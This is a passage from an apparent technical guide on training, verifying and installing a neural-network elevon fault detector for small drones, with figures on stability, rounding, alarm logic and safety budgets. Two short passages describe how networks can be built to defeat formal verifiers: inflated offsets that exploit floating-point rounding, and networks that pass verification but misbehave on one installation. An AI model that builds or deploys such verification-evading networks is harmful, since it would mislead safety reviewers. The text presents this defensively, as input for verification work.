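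Rounding has complicated the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the problem's conditions to within a small tolerance. This slightly enlarged the box, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another was credited with disproving it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the box. If the outputs met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

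For a detector, the team can allow for rounding by reserving some of the margin. If rounding on the flight computer can change each raw score by at most $e$, the measured margin may be too large by $2e$, and the margin between the disturbed scores may shrink by another $2e$. The team should therefore subtract $4e$ from the measured margin before calculating the radius. With $e=0.002$, the example radius falls from 0.283 to 0.282. This reduction is trivial, but $e$ has to be a proven limit and not just the largest difference seen in tests.

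Solvers for semidefinite programs stop when their condition holds to within a small tolerance, so the constant they return can be slightly too low. The team can raise it a little, say from 5 to 5.01, and have a separate program confirm the condition with arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. Branch-and-bound tools usually have no such simple check, because an "unsat" result may depend on thousands of subproblems. The competition's organisers want tools to produce proofs that another program can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal. Until then, a team can run two independently written tools on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as unresolved.

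## Training a detector to meet a stability target

If ordinary sensor errors can change a detector's verdicts, the team has to train a different network, because better proof software will not make the existing one stable. Ducoffe lists three ways to do this: adding altered copies of the training data, constraining the weights, and using certified training, which adjusts the weights until the worst result calculated for each training input is correct. Constraining the weights is the easiest to write as a requirement, because it limits the network's Lipschitz constant before training starts.

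### Capping each layer

The usual constraint is spectral normalisation, which caps the spectral norm of every layer during training. The product of these norms bounds the constant of the whole network. A network with $m$ layers therefore stays within a target $L$ if every layer satisfies

$$\|W_i\|\le L^{1/m}$$

For the two-class version of the example detector, the procedure would run as follows:

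1. **Choose the target.** Covering the full sensor tolerances at a margin of 2 takes a constant of about 3.4.
2. **Divide it among the layers.** The network has three layers, and the cube root of 3.4 is about 1.5.
3. **Train under the caps.** After each training step, the program calculates the norm of each layer. If a norm has grown to 2.0, the program multiplies all the weights in that layer by 0.75.
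4. **Measure the result.** The team measures the finished network with a tighter method such as LipSDP. Suppose the answer is 2.4.
5. **Adjust.** The network is using only part of its allowance. The team raises each cap to about 1.68, trains again and measures again. If the new constant is above 3.4, it lowers the caps.

The target should come from the safety analysis. Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues (2022) describe deriving one from the acceptable disturbance of each output as current practice in many industries. A target for the Lipschitz constant is of little use without a margin. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.1 cuts the constant from 3.4 to 0.34, but it also cuts every margin to a tenth, so the verdicts and certified radii stay the same. A supplier's claim of "a Lipschitz constant below 1" therefore does not by itself show that a detector is stable.

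Two software details can invalidate the guarantee. Training programs often estimate a layer's norm with a few rounds of a calculation that approaches the true value from below, so the layer can end up slightly over its cap. Some programs also store the original weights and divide them by the norm only when the network runs. If an engineer exports those stored weights, the network on the drone will be uncapped, so the final measurement has to use the exported weights.

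Drone researchers have used the method for years, mostly in flight control. *Neural Lander* (2018) applied it to a landing controller, and *Neural-Swarm* (2020) to drones flying close together, rescaling the weights after every batch of training data. *Neural Predictor for Flight Control with Payload* (2024) uses the cap on how fast the network's output can change in a proof that the prediction error stays bounded. These networks estimate quantities with physical units rather than detect faults, so the cap has a direct meaning that it lacks for a detector's raw scores.

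The cap can improve accuracy. Rao, Sundaram and Raghavendra (2022), in *Computationally Light Spectrally Normalized Memory Neuron Network based Estimator for GPS-denied operation*, trained a network to predict the position of a 1.1 kg drone from its motor speeds, orientation and previous position. The typical error was 5.84 cm with a target of 1 and about 50 cm without the cap. A difference this large suggests that the uncapped network had trained badly, so there is little reason to expect a similar gain in fault detection. Rao and colleagues chose a low target because their drone mostly cruised and moved slowly, and they recommend a higher one for sharp manoeuvres. Their bound treats the network's memory as fixed at each step, so it covers an error in the current reading but not the errors that earlier readings left in the memory.

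### A test with a known answer

The true Lipschitz constant of a fault-detection task is normally unknown, which makes it hard to judge whether training has produced an oversensitive network. In *Multivariate Lipschitz Analysis of the Stability of Neural Networks*, Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues got around this by training networks to imitate a formula:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+100x_3-x_2^2$$

Each input ranges from −50 to 50. The slope is 1 for the first input and at most 100 for each of the other two, so the true constant is $\sqrt{1^2+100^2+100^2}=141.4$. The group generated 5,000 random samples and used four-fifths of them to train networks with two inner layers of 30 neurons. They tuned the target until the capped network's overall constant was close to the true one.

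| Sensitivity to | True value | Standard training | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| Second input | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| Third input | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| All inputs | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |
| Normalised squared error | – | 0.007 | 0.011 |

Standard training produced a network with small test errors but a Lipschitz bound more than twice the true constant. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of stability. Some of the excess may come from the measurement, because LipSDP gives an upper bound and covers inputs outside the sampled range.

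Spectral normalisation brought the overall constant down to the right value, but it did not correct the sensitivity to individual inputs. The capped network's bound for the first input is still almost seven times too high. Its bound for the second input is too low, which is a real error because the formula's slope reaches 100 at the edges of the range and the network's slope cannot exceed 76.3. A capped elevon detector could likewise react too much to an accelerometer that hardly matters and too little to a roll rate that matters.

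The squared error rose by more than half. For a harder version of the formula with an extra term $x_1x_3$, it more than doubled, from 0.006 to 0.014. Both errors remain small, but a safety engineer would want to know where they occur. If they are concentrated at the edges of the domain, an average over all samples will not show this.

The team can correct the balance between inputs by changing their scaling. For example, dividing the accelerometer readings by 40 instead of 20 before they enter the network halves the influence that each metre per second squared can have on the scores under the same cap. The team can then check the partial Lipschitz constants to see whether the change worked.

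### Flight times and adversarial training

The same group tested the method on three public datasets and on an air traffic problem from Thales, which employed three of the five authors. The Thales network predicts an airliner's flight time from take-off to landing. It has ten inner layers of 30 neurons, and its inputs include the flight distance, the departure delay and an initial time estimate. The group trained it on 2.2 million samples.

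The group compared spectral normalisation with adversarial training. Each round of adversarial training uses the network's gradients to find, for every training sample, the disturbance of a chosen size that most worsens the network's answer. The disturbed samples are added to the training set with their original answers, and the network trains on both in the next round. For the Thales network, the group disturbed only the five most sensitive inputs, because disturbing all of them worked no better.

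| Task | Standard: constant, mean error | Spectral normalisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.66, 0.0070 | 0.25, 0.0066 | 0.37, 0.0068 |
| Car fuel consumption | 2.75, 0.050 | 0.76, 0.040 | 1.84, 0.042 |
| Boston house prices | 18.56, 2.45 | 8.06, 2.96 | 16.50, 2.35 |
| Thales flight time | 45.46, 496 s | 16.62, 479 s | 34.26, 495 s |

Spectral normalisation cut the constant of the Thales network by 63 per cent and reduced its average error by 17 seconds. The error may have fallen because a capped network has less freedom to fit noise in its training data, an effect that Ducoffe also describes. The group concluded that better stability did not significantly affect performance. That is fair for three of the four tasks, but the error on house prices rose by 21 per cent. The test set for that task held only about 100 of the dataset's 506 records, so the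 rise could be partly chance. The paper does not report how much the results varied over repeated training runs for any of the tasks. The Thales data are also confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the most relevant experiment.

Adversarial training reduced the Lipschitz constant less than spectral normalisation did in every case. This comparison favours spectral normalisation, because its caps directly control that constant. Adversarial training works on the neighbourhoods of the training samples and may leave steep slopes elsewhere, in regions no real flight would reach. For the elevon detector, a fairer comparison would count the test inputs for which a solver can prove the output correct throughout the sensor tolerances. Adversarial training is also practical because its search can use each sensor's own tolerance directly. However, it gives no bound, so all of the proof work remains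 to be done after training. A team can use both methods together.

### The elevon study

The most directly relevant work is the 2022 study by Gupta and colleagues, which applies the whole procedure to small drones. They trained neural networks to detect elevon positioning faults in real time, measured the networks' stability with the Lipschitz constant, and then added spectral normalisation at the design stage. In their abstract, they report that this made the model more stable "while keeping a high level of performance".

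The abstract gives no dataset, inputs, network size, Lipschitz constants or accuracy figures. It describes the result as a trade-off, which suggests that the more stable network lost some accuracy. Based on the abstract, an applicant can cite the study to show that researchers have tried the procedure on this kind of fault and judged the trade-off acceptable, but not to justify a particular stability target or detection rate.

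Anyone who wants to rely on the study should obtain the full chapter, and possibly Gupta's later doctoral thesis, *Stability Quantification of Neural Networks* (2023). They should first check whether the accuracy before and after capping was measured on flights kept out of training. They should then check how the missed detections divide between faint and severe faults, because the capped network could miss most of the faint ones even if overall accuracy drops only slightly. An outside group could also try a similar experiment on the public flight logs that Bronz and colleagues recorded. A second result would be valuable because the same small group of researchers developed the measuring tools and ran both sets of experiments.

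### How far apart healthy and faulty flight are

Fault detection has a limit that no training method can remove. Take a healthy input and a faulty one a distance $d$ apart, and suppose the detector is right about both. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the verdict has to change. If it stays the same within a radius $r_h$ of the healthy input and $r_f$ of the faulty one, then

$$r_h+r_f\le d$$

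The detector can be stable beyond $d/2$ around one of the two inputs, but not around both. This argument does not depend on the detector being a neural network, so it also applies to the Minnesota residual and any other detector, and it holds for every norm.

The table below applies the limit to the example drone under three assumptions: the drone rolls steadily for the whole half second, the fault changes only the roll rate, and the healthy and faulty drones fly at the same airspeed with the same commands. The gyro tolerance is 2.75 degrees per second. When the team measures distance in tolerances, $d/2$ must be more than 1 for the detector to be stable throughout the tolerances. For a proof from a single Lipschitz constant, $d/2$ must be more than 0.42 in Euclidean distance.

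| Fault and manoeuvre | Change in roll rate | $d/2$ in tolerances | $d/2$ in Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevon at half effectiveness, rolling at 20°/s | 5°/s | 0.9 | 0.125 |
| The same fault, rolling at 40°/s | 10°/s | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Elevon stuck at trim, rolling at 80°/s | 40°/s | 7.3 | 1.0 |

The slight fault in the gentle roll fails both tests. No detector can classify it correctly under every allowed error, although one might still recognise it on most flights because ordinary random noise has a length of only about 0.05. The stuck elevon passes both tests easily, so if the detector is unstable for that fault, the problem is its training.

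In the middle case, the requirement is achievable, and a solver that works with the separate sensor tolerances might prove that a detector meets it. A single Lipschitz constant cannot prove this, because it must also allow for errors concentrated in the roll gyro that far exceed that sensor's tolerance. For this drone, a single constant can only cover faults that change the roll rate by about 17 degrees per second or more, while the tolerances themselves make it possible to cover any fault above 5.5 degrees per second. Repeatedly lowering the target in the hope of certifying the middle case will only damage the detector. Partial constants close some of the gap, and closing the rest requires the solver.

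The relevant $d$ is the distance to the closest healthy input anywhere in the operational design domain, which may come from a different flying condition. For a given elevon deflection, the roll rate is roughly proportional to airspeed, so a healthy drone flying a quarter slower rolls about as slowly as one with an elevon at half effectiveness. The example detector has no airspeed signal, so its inputs can be almost identical in the two cases, however hard the drone rolls. An elevon stuck at trim is easier to recognise because it halves the roll rate, and a healthy drone would probably have stalled at half its normal speed.

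Bauer and colleagues divide the task on a two-elevon drone into detecting a failure, identifying which elevon has failed, and tolerating it. A weak left elevon and a weak right one slow a roll by the same amount, so a detector must distinguish them mainly by the pitching motion. If the pitch rates in the two cases differ by 4 degrees per second, half that difference is less than the gyro tolerance. A detector could then be stable in detecting a fault but unstable in identifying which elevon has failed, so the team has to check the distance between the two kinds of fault as well as the distance from each to healthy flight.

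A team can estimate the distances between faulty and healthy inputs before training a detector by finding the healthy input nearest to each faulty one in its noise-free simulations. Half of that distance is the largest stability radius any detector could achieve around both inputs. More data can only bring the nearest healthy input closer, so the estimate is optimistic.

### When sensor errors exceed the limit

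If the tolerances exceed $d/2$, the team has to change the inputs, the sensors or the requirement. Adversarial training with such tolerances makes the problem worse, because it can produce two identical inputs with opposite labels.

**Longer windows.** A longer window averages out random noise, but this helps only if the requirement treats the noise as random. The example requirement allows all 25 readings of a gyro to be too high by the full 2.75 degrees per second, which noise alone would practically never cause. The team could add a limit on the average error. Four standard deviations of noise are 1.2 degrees per second for one reading, but 0.24 for the average of 25 independent readings. With bias, rounding and delay included, the average error is then at most about 1.8 degrees per second. The smallest separable change in roll rate falls from 5.5 to 3.6 degrees per second, which makes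 the slight fault in the table detectable in principle. An exact solver can handle the new limit as extra linear conditions on the inputs.

A two-second window would lower the figure only to 3.3, because averaging does not remove bias. The window would also take two seconds to fill with faulty readings, and the backup controller may need that time.

Halving the gyro's noise and bias would reduce the gyro's tolerance from 2.75 to 1.9 degrees per second. Cutting the timing delay from 5 milliseconds to 1 would reduce it almost as much, to 1.95, and may require only a software change. An airspeed sensor would do more than either change to help the detector distinguish a weak elevon from slow flight.

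**A larger minimum detectable fault.** The team can also relax the requirement by raising the smallest fault size the detector has to find. When the example drone rolls at 20 degrees per second, a fault is distinguishable from healthy flight only if one elevon has lost more than about 55 per cent of its effectiveness. At 40 degrees per second, the figure is about 28 per cent. The requirement could set these figures as the minimum at each roll rate. The safety engineers would then have to show that the normal controller can fly the drone safely with any smaller fault. If it cannot, those faults count as missed detections against the allowance from the hazard assessment.

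### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Spectral normalisation excludes some functions that meet its Lipschitz target. The Minnesota method takes the absolute value of a residual, and a neural detector needs to compute something similar, since a roll that is too fast can be as suspicious as one that is too slow. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But if a ReLU network has one inner layer and both spectral norms are capped at 1, the steepest V shape it can produce is $|x|/2$, however many neurons it has. This is because some neurons have to handle positive values and others negative ones, and each cap applies to all of them together.

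Researchers have recently looked for networks that keep their Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without this loss. Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm is still the simplest way to guarantee that bound, and *Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this method. The alternative is to design layers that cannot amplify a disturbance, whatever weights training produces.

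*Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025), a textbook chapter, treats a network's layers as steps in the motion of a system and builds non-expansive networks, meaning networks that never move two inputs further apart. A well-known layer of this kind is

$$h=x-\tau\,W^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}$$

When $\sigma$ is ReLU, each layer takes a gradient descent step on a convex function. If the step size $\tau$ stays within the limit, the step cannot move two points farther apart. A designer can therefore stack any number of these layers and keep the Lipschitz constant at most 1.

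Another approach combines orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length, with an activation function $\sigma$ that sorts its inputs in pairs. Sorting also preserves length, and it solves the problem of the V shape because the network can compute $|x|$ exactly while every layer has a norm of 1. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. Sorting puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$, which gives $|x|$.

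Pauli's work at the University of Stuttgart on one-dimensional convolutional networks looks especially useful for the elevon detector. These networks slide the same small set of weights along a signal, so they suit a window of sensor readings. In Pauli's method, the network's parameters automatically satisfy a matrix condition that limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so no layer has to be checked or rescaled during training. One of the tools is the Cayley transform, a formula that turns freely chosen numbers into an orthogonal matrix. Delattre combines new Lipschitz-constrained layers with a training penalty on the curvature of the error. The penalty makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, which could help when the flight computer stores the weights with fewer digits.

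In theory, a limit of 1 need not reduce a detector's accuracy. Suppose the score is the distance from the input to the boundary between healthy and faulty, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input, so it has a constant of 1, and it can reproduce any boundary. Its size is also the exact radius within which the verdict holds. With the boundary halfway between healthy and faulty flight, the detector would reach the $d/2$ limit, so a loss of accuracy is unavoidable only where the required radius is larger than $d/2$.

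In practice, training may not find that score. Image classifiers built to be 1-Lipschitz have generally been less accurate than unconstrained ones. The small regression networks described above mostly lost little accuracy or even improved, which is encouraging for a detector of similar size, but they did not have to separate two classes that lie close together. There is too little published evidence on elevon faults to estimate how much a strict target reduces accuracy.

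The accuracy a detector loses to meet a stability target depends partly on how its scores are scaled during training, a setting that is easy to overlook. If a 1-Lipschitz detector gives the slight fault in the table and the matching healthy input equal and opposite raw scores, the fault's score can be at most 0.125. The final sigmoid function turns 0.125 into 0.53, so the training loss for a perfectly placed verdict is barely better than for a guess. Developers usually correct this by multiplying the scores by a constant during training. With a factor of 40, the same score becomes 0.993. With a small factor, training keeps widening margins even on inputs the detector already classifies correctly, while a large factor shifts the emphasis to classifying borderline inputs correctly.

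The example team should therefore train several networks with different factors and use the validation set to compare their missed detections in each band of fault severity, their false alarms per hour, and the share of their verdicts that are both correct and proved stable. Overall accuracy would be misleading, since a detector that never raises an alarm scores well and has a Lipschitz constant of zero. After choosing a network, the team has to measure the constant again with the rounded weights that the flight computer will use, because rounding can make a matrix slightly non-orthogonal and push the constant above 1.

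## Installing the detector and arguing that the aircraft is safe

A stability proof usually covers a network that calculates with exact numbers. The compiled code on the drone rounds after almost every operation, shares a processor with the autopilot and sends its output to logic that can change how the drone flies. The applicant has to show that the proof still holds for that code, and that the drone stays safe when the detector is wrong.

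### From the trained model to the flight computer

Training programs usually store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A flight computer may keep that format or use a smaller one, such as 16-bit floating point or 8-bit integers. Converting to a smaller format, called quantisation, rounds every weight, which slightly changes the network. The team should therefore quantise first and run the stability proof on the rounded weights. The installed network will then differ from the one in the proof only by the rounding during each calculation.

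When a layer adds up $n$ products, the rounding error in each floating-point sum is at most about

$$n\,u\sum_i|w_i x_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single operation. The first layer of the example network adds 200 products. In 32-bit arithmetic, $u$ is about $6\times10^{-8}$, which limits the error to about 0.0012 per cent of the combined size of the products. In 16-bit arithmetic the limit is nearly 10 per cent, which is probably too loose for a useful proof.

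The combined size of the products can be far larger than their sum when large positive and negative terms cancel. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this to defeat a program that certifies networks from their Lipschitz constants. Murray added a million to every neuron in an image classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the inflated values caused rounding errors that were large compared with the differences between scores.

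The altered classifier was still 98.33 per cent accurate, down from 98.40, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Offsets have no effect on a Lipschitz constant, so the program could not detect the problem. Spectral normalisation does not limit offsets either, so the elevon team should check the size of all 50.

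Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such offsets. On three normally trained networks, Murray found no failures of this kind among the test images at the standard radii. The only failures were at radii of about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. Rounding is therefore a small correction for a detector with a good margin. For two classes, Murray's corrected check amounts to

$$M>\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|+D$$

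where $D$ limits the total effect of rounding on the margin, both at the input itself and at any input within the radius. On a two-class task with 28 inputs, this check certified 0.42 percentage points fewer inputs than the exact-arithmetic version when the hidden layers had 128 neurons, and 5.93 points fewer when they had 1,024. Measuring part of the rounding error with a 64-bit run reduced the loss to at most 1.4 points. The example network is much smaller, so it should lose little. In 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified nothing on any of the networks. Murray's theory also excludes functions such as the sigmoid, which add rounding of their own. The elevon detector can avoid this problem by comparing its raw scores with zero.

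The order of the additions also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, while $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences, so that they pass verification but misbehave only on a particular installation. Building such a network takes a malicious developer, so the risk mainly concerns teams that buy their weights from someone else. For other teams, the practical lesson is to record the compiler, its settings and the processor in the safety case, and to repeat the comparison with the trained model if any of them changes.

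Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative with bounded rounding error. With 8-bit integers, the example network's first-layer sums are exact regardless of the order of addition, because no total can exceed about 3.2 million and a 32-bit integer can hold values over 2 billion. But 8-bit integers also make the inputs coarser. If the 8-bit steps cover −1 to 1 in network units, rounding can shift a gyro reading by 0.39 degrees per second, a seventh of its tolerance.

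The proof program can also make rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* describes another certifier that calculated Lipschitz bounds of zero for a network with tiny weights, then certified every output against disturbances of any size. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a safe bound of about $7.3\times10^{-12}$ for the same network. A reviewer can catch such errors by asking the team to run the proof program on a few networks known to be unstable.

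Conversion tools may also introduce errors. Under DO-178C, a team can either qualify a tool, by showing that it is dependable enough for the job, or check its output. Checking is easier for a network this small. A short script can compare all 6,994 numbers in the flight software with those in the frozen model, and the team can then run stored test inputs on the flight computer.

**Timing.** The example network needs 6,944 multiplications for each verdict. At ten processor cycles each, a 480 MHz chip would take about 0.15 of the 20 milliseconds available. The loops always run the same number of times, so the network's computing time hardly varies, but interrupts, slow memory access and other tasks can delay the verdict. Tests may not capture the longest possible delay, so the team has to calculate a limit from the compiled code and the processor's behaviour, or justify a safety margin on top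 of the measurements. The software should treat a late verdict as missing, never as "healthy".

### A detector that fits on a small flight controller

In *Propeller Fault Detection and Isolation for Multirotor Drones*, Baldini, Felicetti and colleagues (2026) show how much a cheap flight controller can run. They designed a detector that combines equations of motion with a small neural network to detect chipped propellers on a 1.55 kg six-rotor drone.

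The equations form six observers, one per propeller. Each observer predicts the drone's motion from the motor commands and battery voltage, then compares the prediction with the measured motion to produce a residual. The residual is unaffected by a loss of lift on the observer's own propeller but changes with a loss on any other. If propeller 3 chips, residual 3 stays near zero while the other five shift. Each residual has three useful components, which gives 18 numbers. The software averages each number over 25 readings, or 0.0625 seconds, and passes the averages to a network with 18 hidden neurons and seven outputs, one for each propeller and one for "no fault".

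The battery model was essential because lift varied more between full and low charge than it did when a blade lost 1.1 of its 11 centimetres. Without the voltage correction, the retrained network's accuracy was 48 per cent, and its output was "no fault" in most cases. With the correction, accuracy reached 95.04 per cent on flight paths not used in training, with a standard deviation of 6.28 points across the tests.

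Baldini and colleagues also applied a conventional statistical test to the same residuals.

| Result | Statistical test | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy windows flagged | 5.75% | 3.4% |
| Faulty windows reported as healthy | about 0.6% | 4 to 6% |
| Faulty windows assigned to the right propeller | about 70% | about 93% |
| Longest computing time | 0.081 ms | 0.110 ms |

The network is better at identifying the damaged propeller, but the statistical test misses far fewer faults. A designer could use the test to detect a fault and the network to locate it, so that an error in the network would no longer hide the fault completely.

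The computing times were measured in a processor-in-the-loop test, in which a real flight controller, the Pixhawk 6C, ran the code while a computer simulated the aircraft. They include the control law, the observers and the detector. The longest was 4.4 per cent of the 2.5 milliseconds available in each control cycle. This is good evidence that such a detector can run on standard hardware, although it does not prove an upper limit on the computing time.

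The evidence on detection is weaker. All 48 flights were simulated, using lift curves measured on a test bench. At 16 decisions a second, a 3.4 per cent rate of wrong healthy verdicts comes to about 1,960 an hour, which is far too many for an autopilot to act directly on the detector's output.

### Turning verdicts into alarms

Autopilots usually wait for several verdicts of "faulty" before they act, a practice engineers call persistence. Suppose the example autopilot uses ten verdicts a second, or 36,000 an hour. If 0.1 per cent of the verdicts on a healthy aircraft are wrong, acting on every "faulty" verdict would cause 36 false alarms an hour. If the autopilot waited for three in a row and errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive errors would be $0.001^3$, and false alarms would drop to 3.6 per 100,000 hours.

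The errors are not independent. At ten verdicts a second, successive half-second windows share 20 of their 25 readings, so a gust that fools the network once will probably fool it again. Let $p$ be the share of wrong verdicts and $c$ the chance that another wrong verdict follows one. If that chance stays the same throughout a run of errors, the number of false alarms per hour after three wrong verdicts in a row is about

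$$36{,}000\,p\,(1-c)\,c^2$$

| Chance that the next verdict is also wrong | Separate alarms per hour without persistence | With three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 36 | 0.000036 |
| 50% | 18 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Assuming independence can therefore underestimate the false alarm rate by a factor of 100,000. In a detector without persistence, correlation instead lowers the false alarm rate, because wrong verdicts cluster into fewer separate alarms. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) found this effect in a satellite navigation monitor that compares each sample with a single threshold. After a run of samples without an alert, the probability of a false alert was less than a sixth of the value calculated for independent noise.

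Verdicts spaced half a second apart would not share any readings, but a gyro bias or a twisted wing lasts the whole flight and could still affect all of them. Similarly, the propeller detector's windows do not overlap, but each simulated motor had a fixed lift error that could affect every window in a flight. The reliable method is to run the complete alarm logic on whole recorded flights and count the alarms.

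Persistence also delays real alarms. Three verdicts at ten a second add at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and three separate half-second windows add a full second. Faint faults suffer most. If the detector flags each faulty window with probability $q$, independently, the average number of verdicts before three in a row is

$$\frac{1-q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3}$$

This gives 3.7 verdicts for $q=0.9$, 14 for $q=0.5$ and 155 for $q=0.2$, or about 0.4, 1.4 and 15.5 seconds. The longest of these delays is well beyond the nine seconds that the Minnesota group estimated it could tolerate. The team should therefore choose the persistence rule together with the smallest fault it has to detect, and measure delay from the moment the elevon fails.

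### Protection around the network

Simple checks should run before the network to catch failures that no stability proof covers. The software can reject readings outside the sensor's range, late messages, and runs of 25 identical gyro readings.

A harder task is to recognise inputs that are individually plausible but unlike anything in the training data. One method rejects any input that is further than a set limit from the nearest training input. In a fault detector, this can reject real faults, because they are also unusual. If the filter rejects data from a badly broken elevon and the software then reports "healthy", the filter has caused a missed detection. The software should instead report "no verdict" for a rejected input and pass the decision to another detector.

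A residual based on equations of motion, like the Minnesota group's, is an obvious choice for a second, independent detector. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017) applies a systematic method for finding such residuals to a fixed-wing drone. The method searches the aircraft's equations for relations that can be checked from known signals, without duplicate sensors.

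The second detector helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the network. Suppose the network misses 2 per cent of faults and the residual misses 10 per cent. If either can raise the alarm, the pair misses 0.2 per cent of faults when their misses are independent, but 2 per cent if the residual misses every fault that the network misses. Both could easily miss an elevon stuck at trim in level flight.

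False alarms depend even more on whether the two detectors err independently. Suppose the network gives one false alarm per 100 hours and the residual detector gives one per 50, and the autopilot acts only when both sound within a second of each other. Independent false alarms would coincide about once in nine million hours. If the same gusts trigger both, the rate could stay at one per 100 hours. The team has to run both detectors on the same flights and count how often they are wrong together.

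Conventional detectors also vary widely. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* compared methods, each set to detect 80 per cent of faults, on chipped propeller blades. Its own statistical method gave false alarms on 20.4 per cent of healthy data, against 55.1 per cent for CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations over time. Two neural detectors that learn to reproduce normal signals gave 41.9 and 71.3 per cent. The paper considers 20.4 per cent acceptable for a monitoring system in which a missed fault is worse than a false alarm, but an autopilot that switched controllers on such alarms would switch constantly.

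*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the response an alarm triggers. An automatic system that pulls a military aircraft away from the ground must have very few false alarms, because each one interrupts the mission. Lift doors can reopen unnecessarily without much harm, but must not miss a person in the doorway. Elevon fault detection could use both approaches. An alarm from either detector would make the autopilot stop sharp manoeuvres and command a small test roll, which would reveal a stuck elevon. The backup controller would take over only if both detectors raised an alarm or the aircraft failed the test roll. The designers must also include a way to return to the normal controller if later evidence shows that the elevon works.

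A safety net is a stricter form of protection that stores the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests this on two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose correct advice is already recorded in large tables. The researchers ran the networks on every entry and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct advice in a smaller table. In operation, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest entry, checks the smaller table first, and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

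| System | Networks | Entries handled correctly by the networks | Size of networks | Size of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 40 | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Vertical advice | 9 | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combination matches the original table at every entry, and the paper argues that this meets several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one on generalisation. The guarantee does not cover situations between entries, where the answer depends on the rounding.

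The method does not transfer to the elevon detector. The collision-avoidance networks have three or four inputs each, while the detector has 200, and nobody has a complete table of its correct outputs. Inputs that occur in both healthy and faulty flight have no single correct output to put in such a table. A team could store known mistakes and override them, but later flights would almost never reproduce those 200 numbers exactly.

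### When protection lowers the required level

EASA can relax the assurance required of the network if another part of the system guards against its errors. To claim this credit, the applicant needs to show that the protection catches every harmful output in time, does not share the network's causes of failure, and meets the assurance level that its own role requires.

For the elevon detector, which of the network's errors are guarded against depends on how the autopilot combines the network's alarm with the residual's. If the autopilot switches controllers only when both alarms are raised, a false alarm from the network can't cause a switch alone, but a missed detection by the network blocks a correct alarm from the residual. If either alarm is enough, the residual covers the network's misses, but any false alarm from the network causes a switch. Either rule therefore supports a lower level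 for only one kind of error.

The test roll can cover both if it is safe to perform with a broken elevon and gives a clear result. The applicant would then have to assure the test-roll logic at the higher level. That logic is ordinary software with a few thresholds, so established methods apply. The remaining weakness is that the network, the residual and the test roll share gyros. If one faulty gyro can cause errors in all three at once, the network should keep its original assurance level.

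### The safety argument for the elevon detector

The worked example is the most demanding role at SAIL IV, in which the detector switches the drone to its backup controller and the network needs level C. Where EASA expects numbers, its limit of $10^{-5}$ losses of control per flight hour has to cover more than missed faults:

$$\lambda\,(m+w+b)+f\,g+o<10^{-5}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hourly rate of elevon failures. Of those failures, $m$ is the fraction that the detector misses or reports too late, $w$ is the fraction for which it identifies the wrong elevon, and $b$ is the fraction in which the backup controller fails after a correct alarm. False switches to the backup controller happen $f$ times an hour, each with a probability $g$ of losing control. The term $o$ covers all other technical failures.

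If an elevon fails once per 1,000 hours, the team might allow 0.5 per cent for $m$ and 0.1 per cent each for $w$ and $b$, which uses $7\times10^{-6}$. One false switch per 10,000 hours, with a 1 per cent chance of losing control each time, uses another $10^{-6}$. That leaves $2\times10^{-6}$ for the rest of the drone.

Flight tests alone could not support these figures. The team would need about 600 independent faults without a miss to show a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, and 30,000 hours without a false switch to show a rate of one per 10,000 hours. Servomotors that fail once per 10,000 hours would help more than a better network, because the team could then allow a miss rate $m$ of 5 per cent and would need only 59 faults without a miss to show it.

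| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports dangerous elevon faults in time | Injected and physical faults on flights kept out of training; longest delay in each operating band | Test faults resemble those in service | Intermittent faults; surfaces stuck at trim |
| Ordinary sensor errors do not change correct verdicts | Solver results for the sampled inputs, with open cases counted as failures | The tolerances and the simulator are right | Inputs between the samples |
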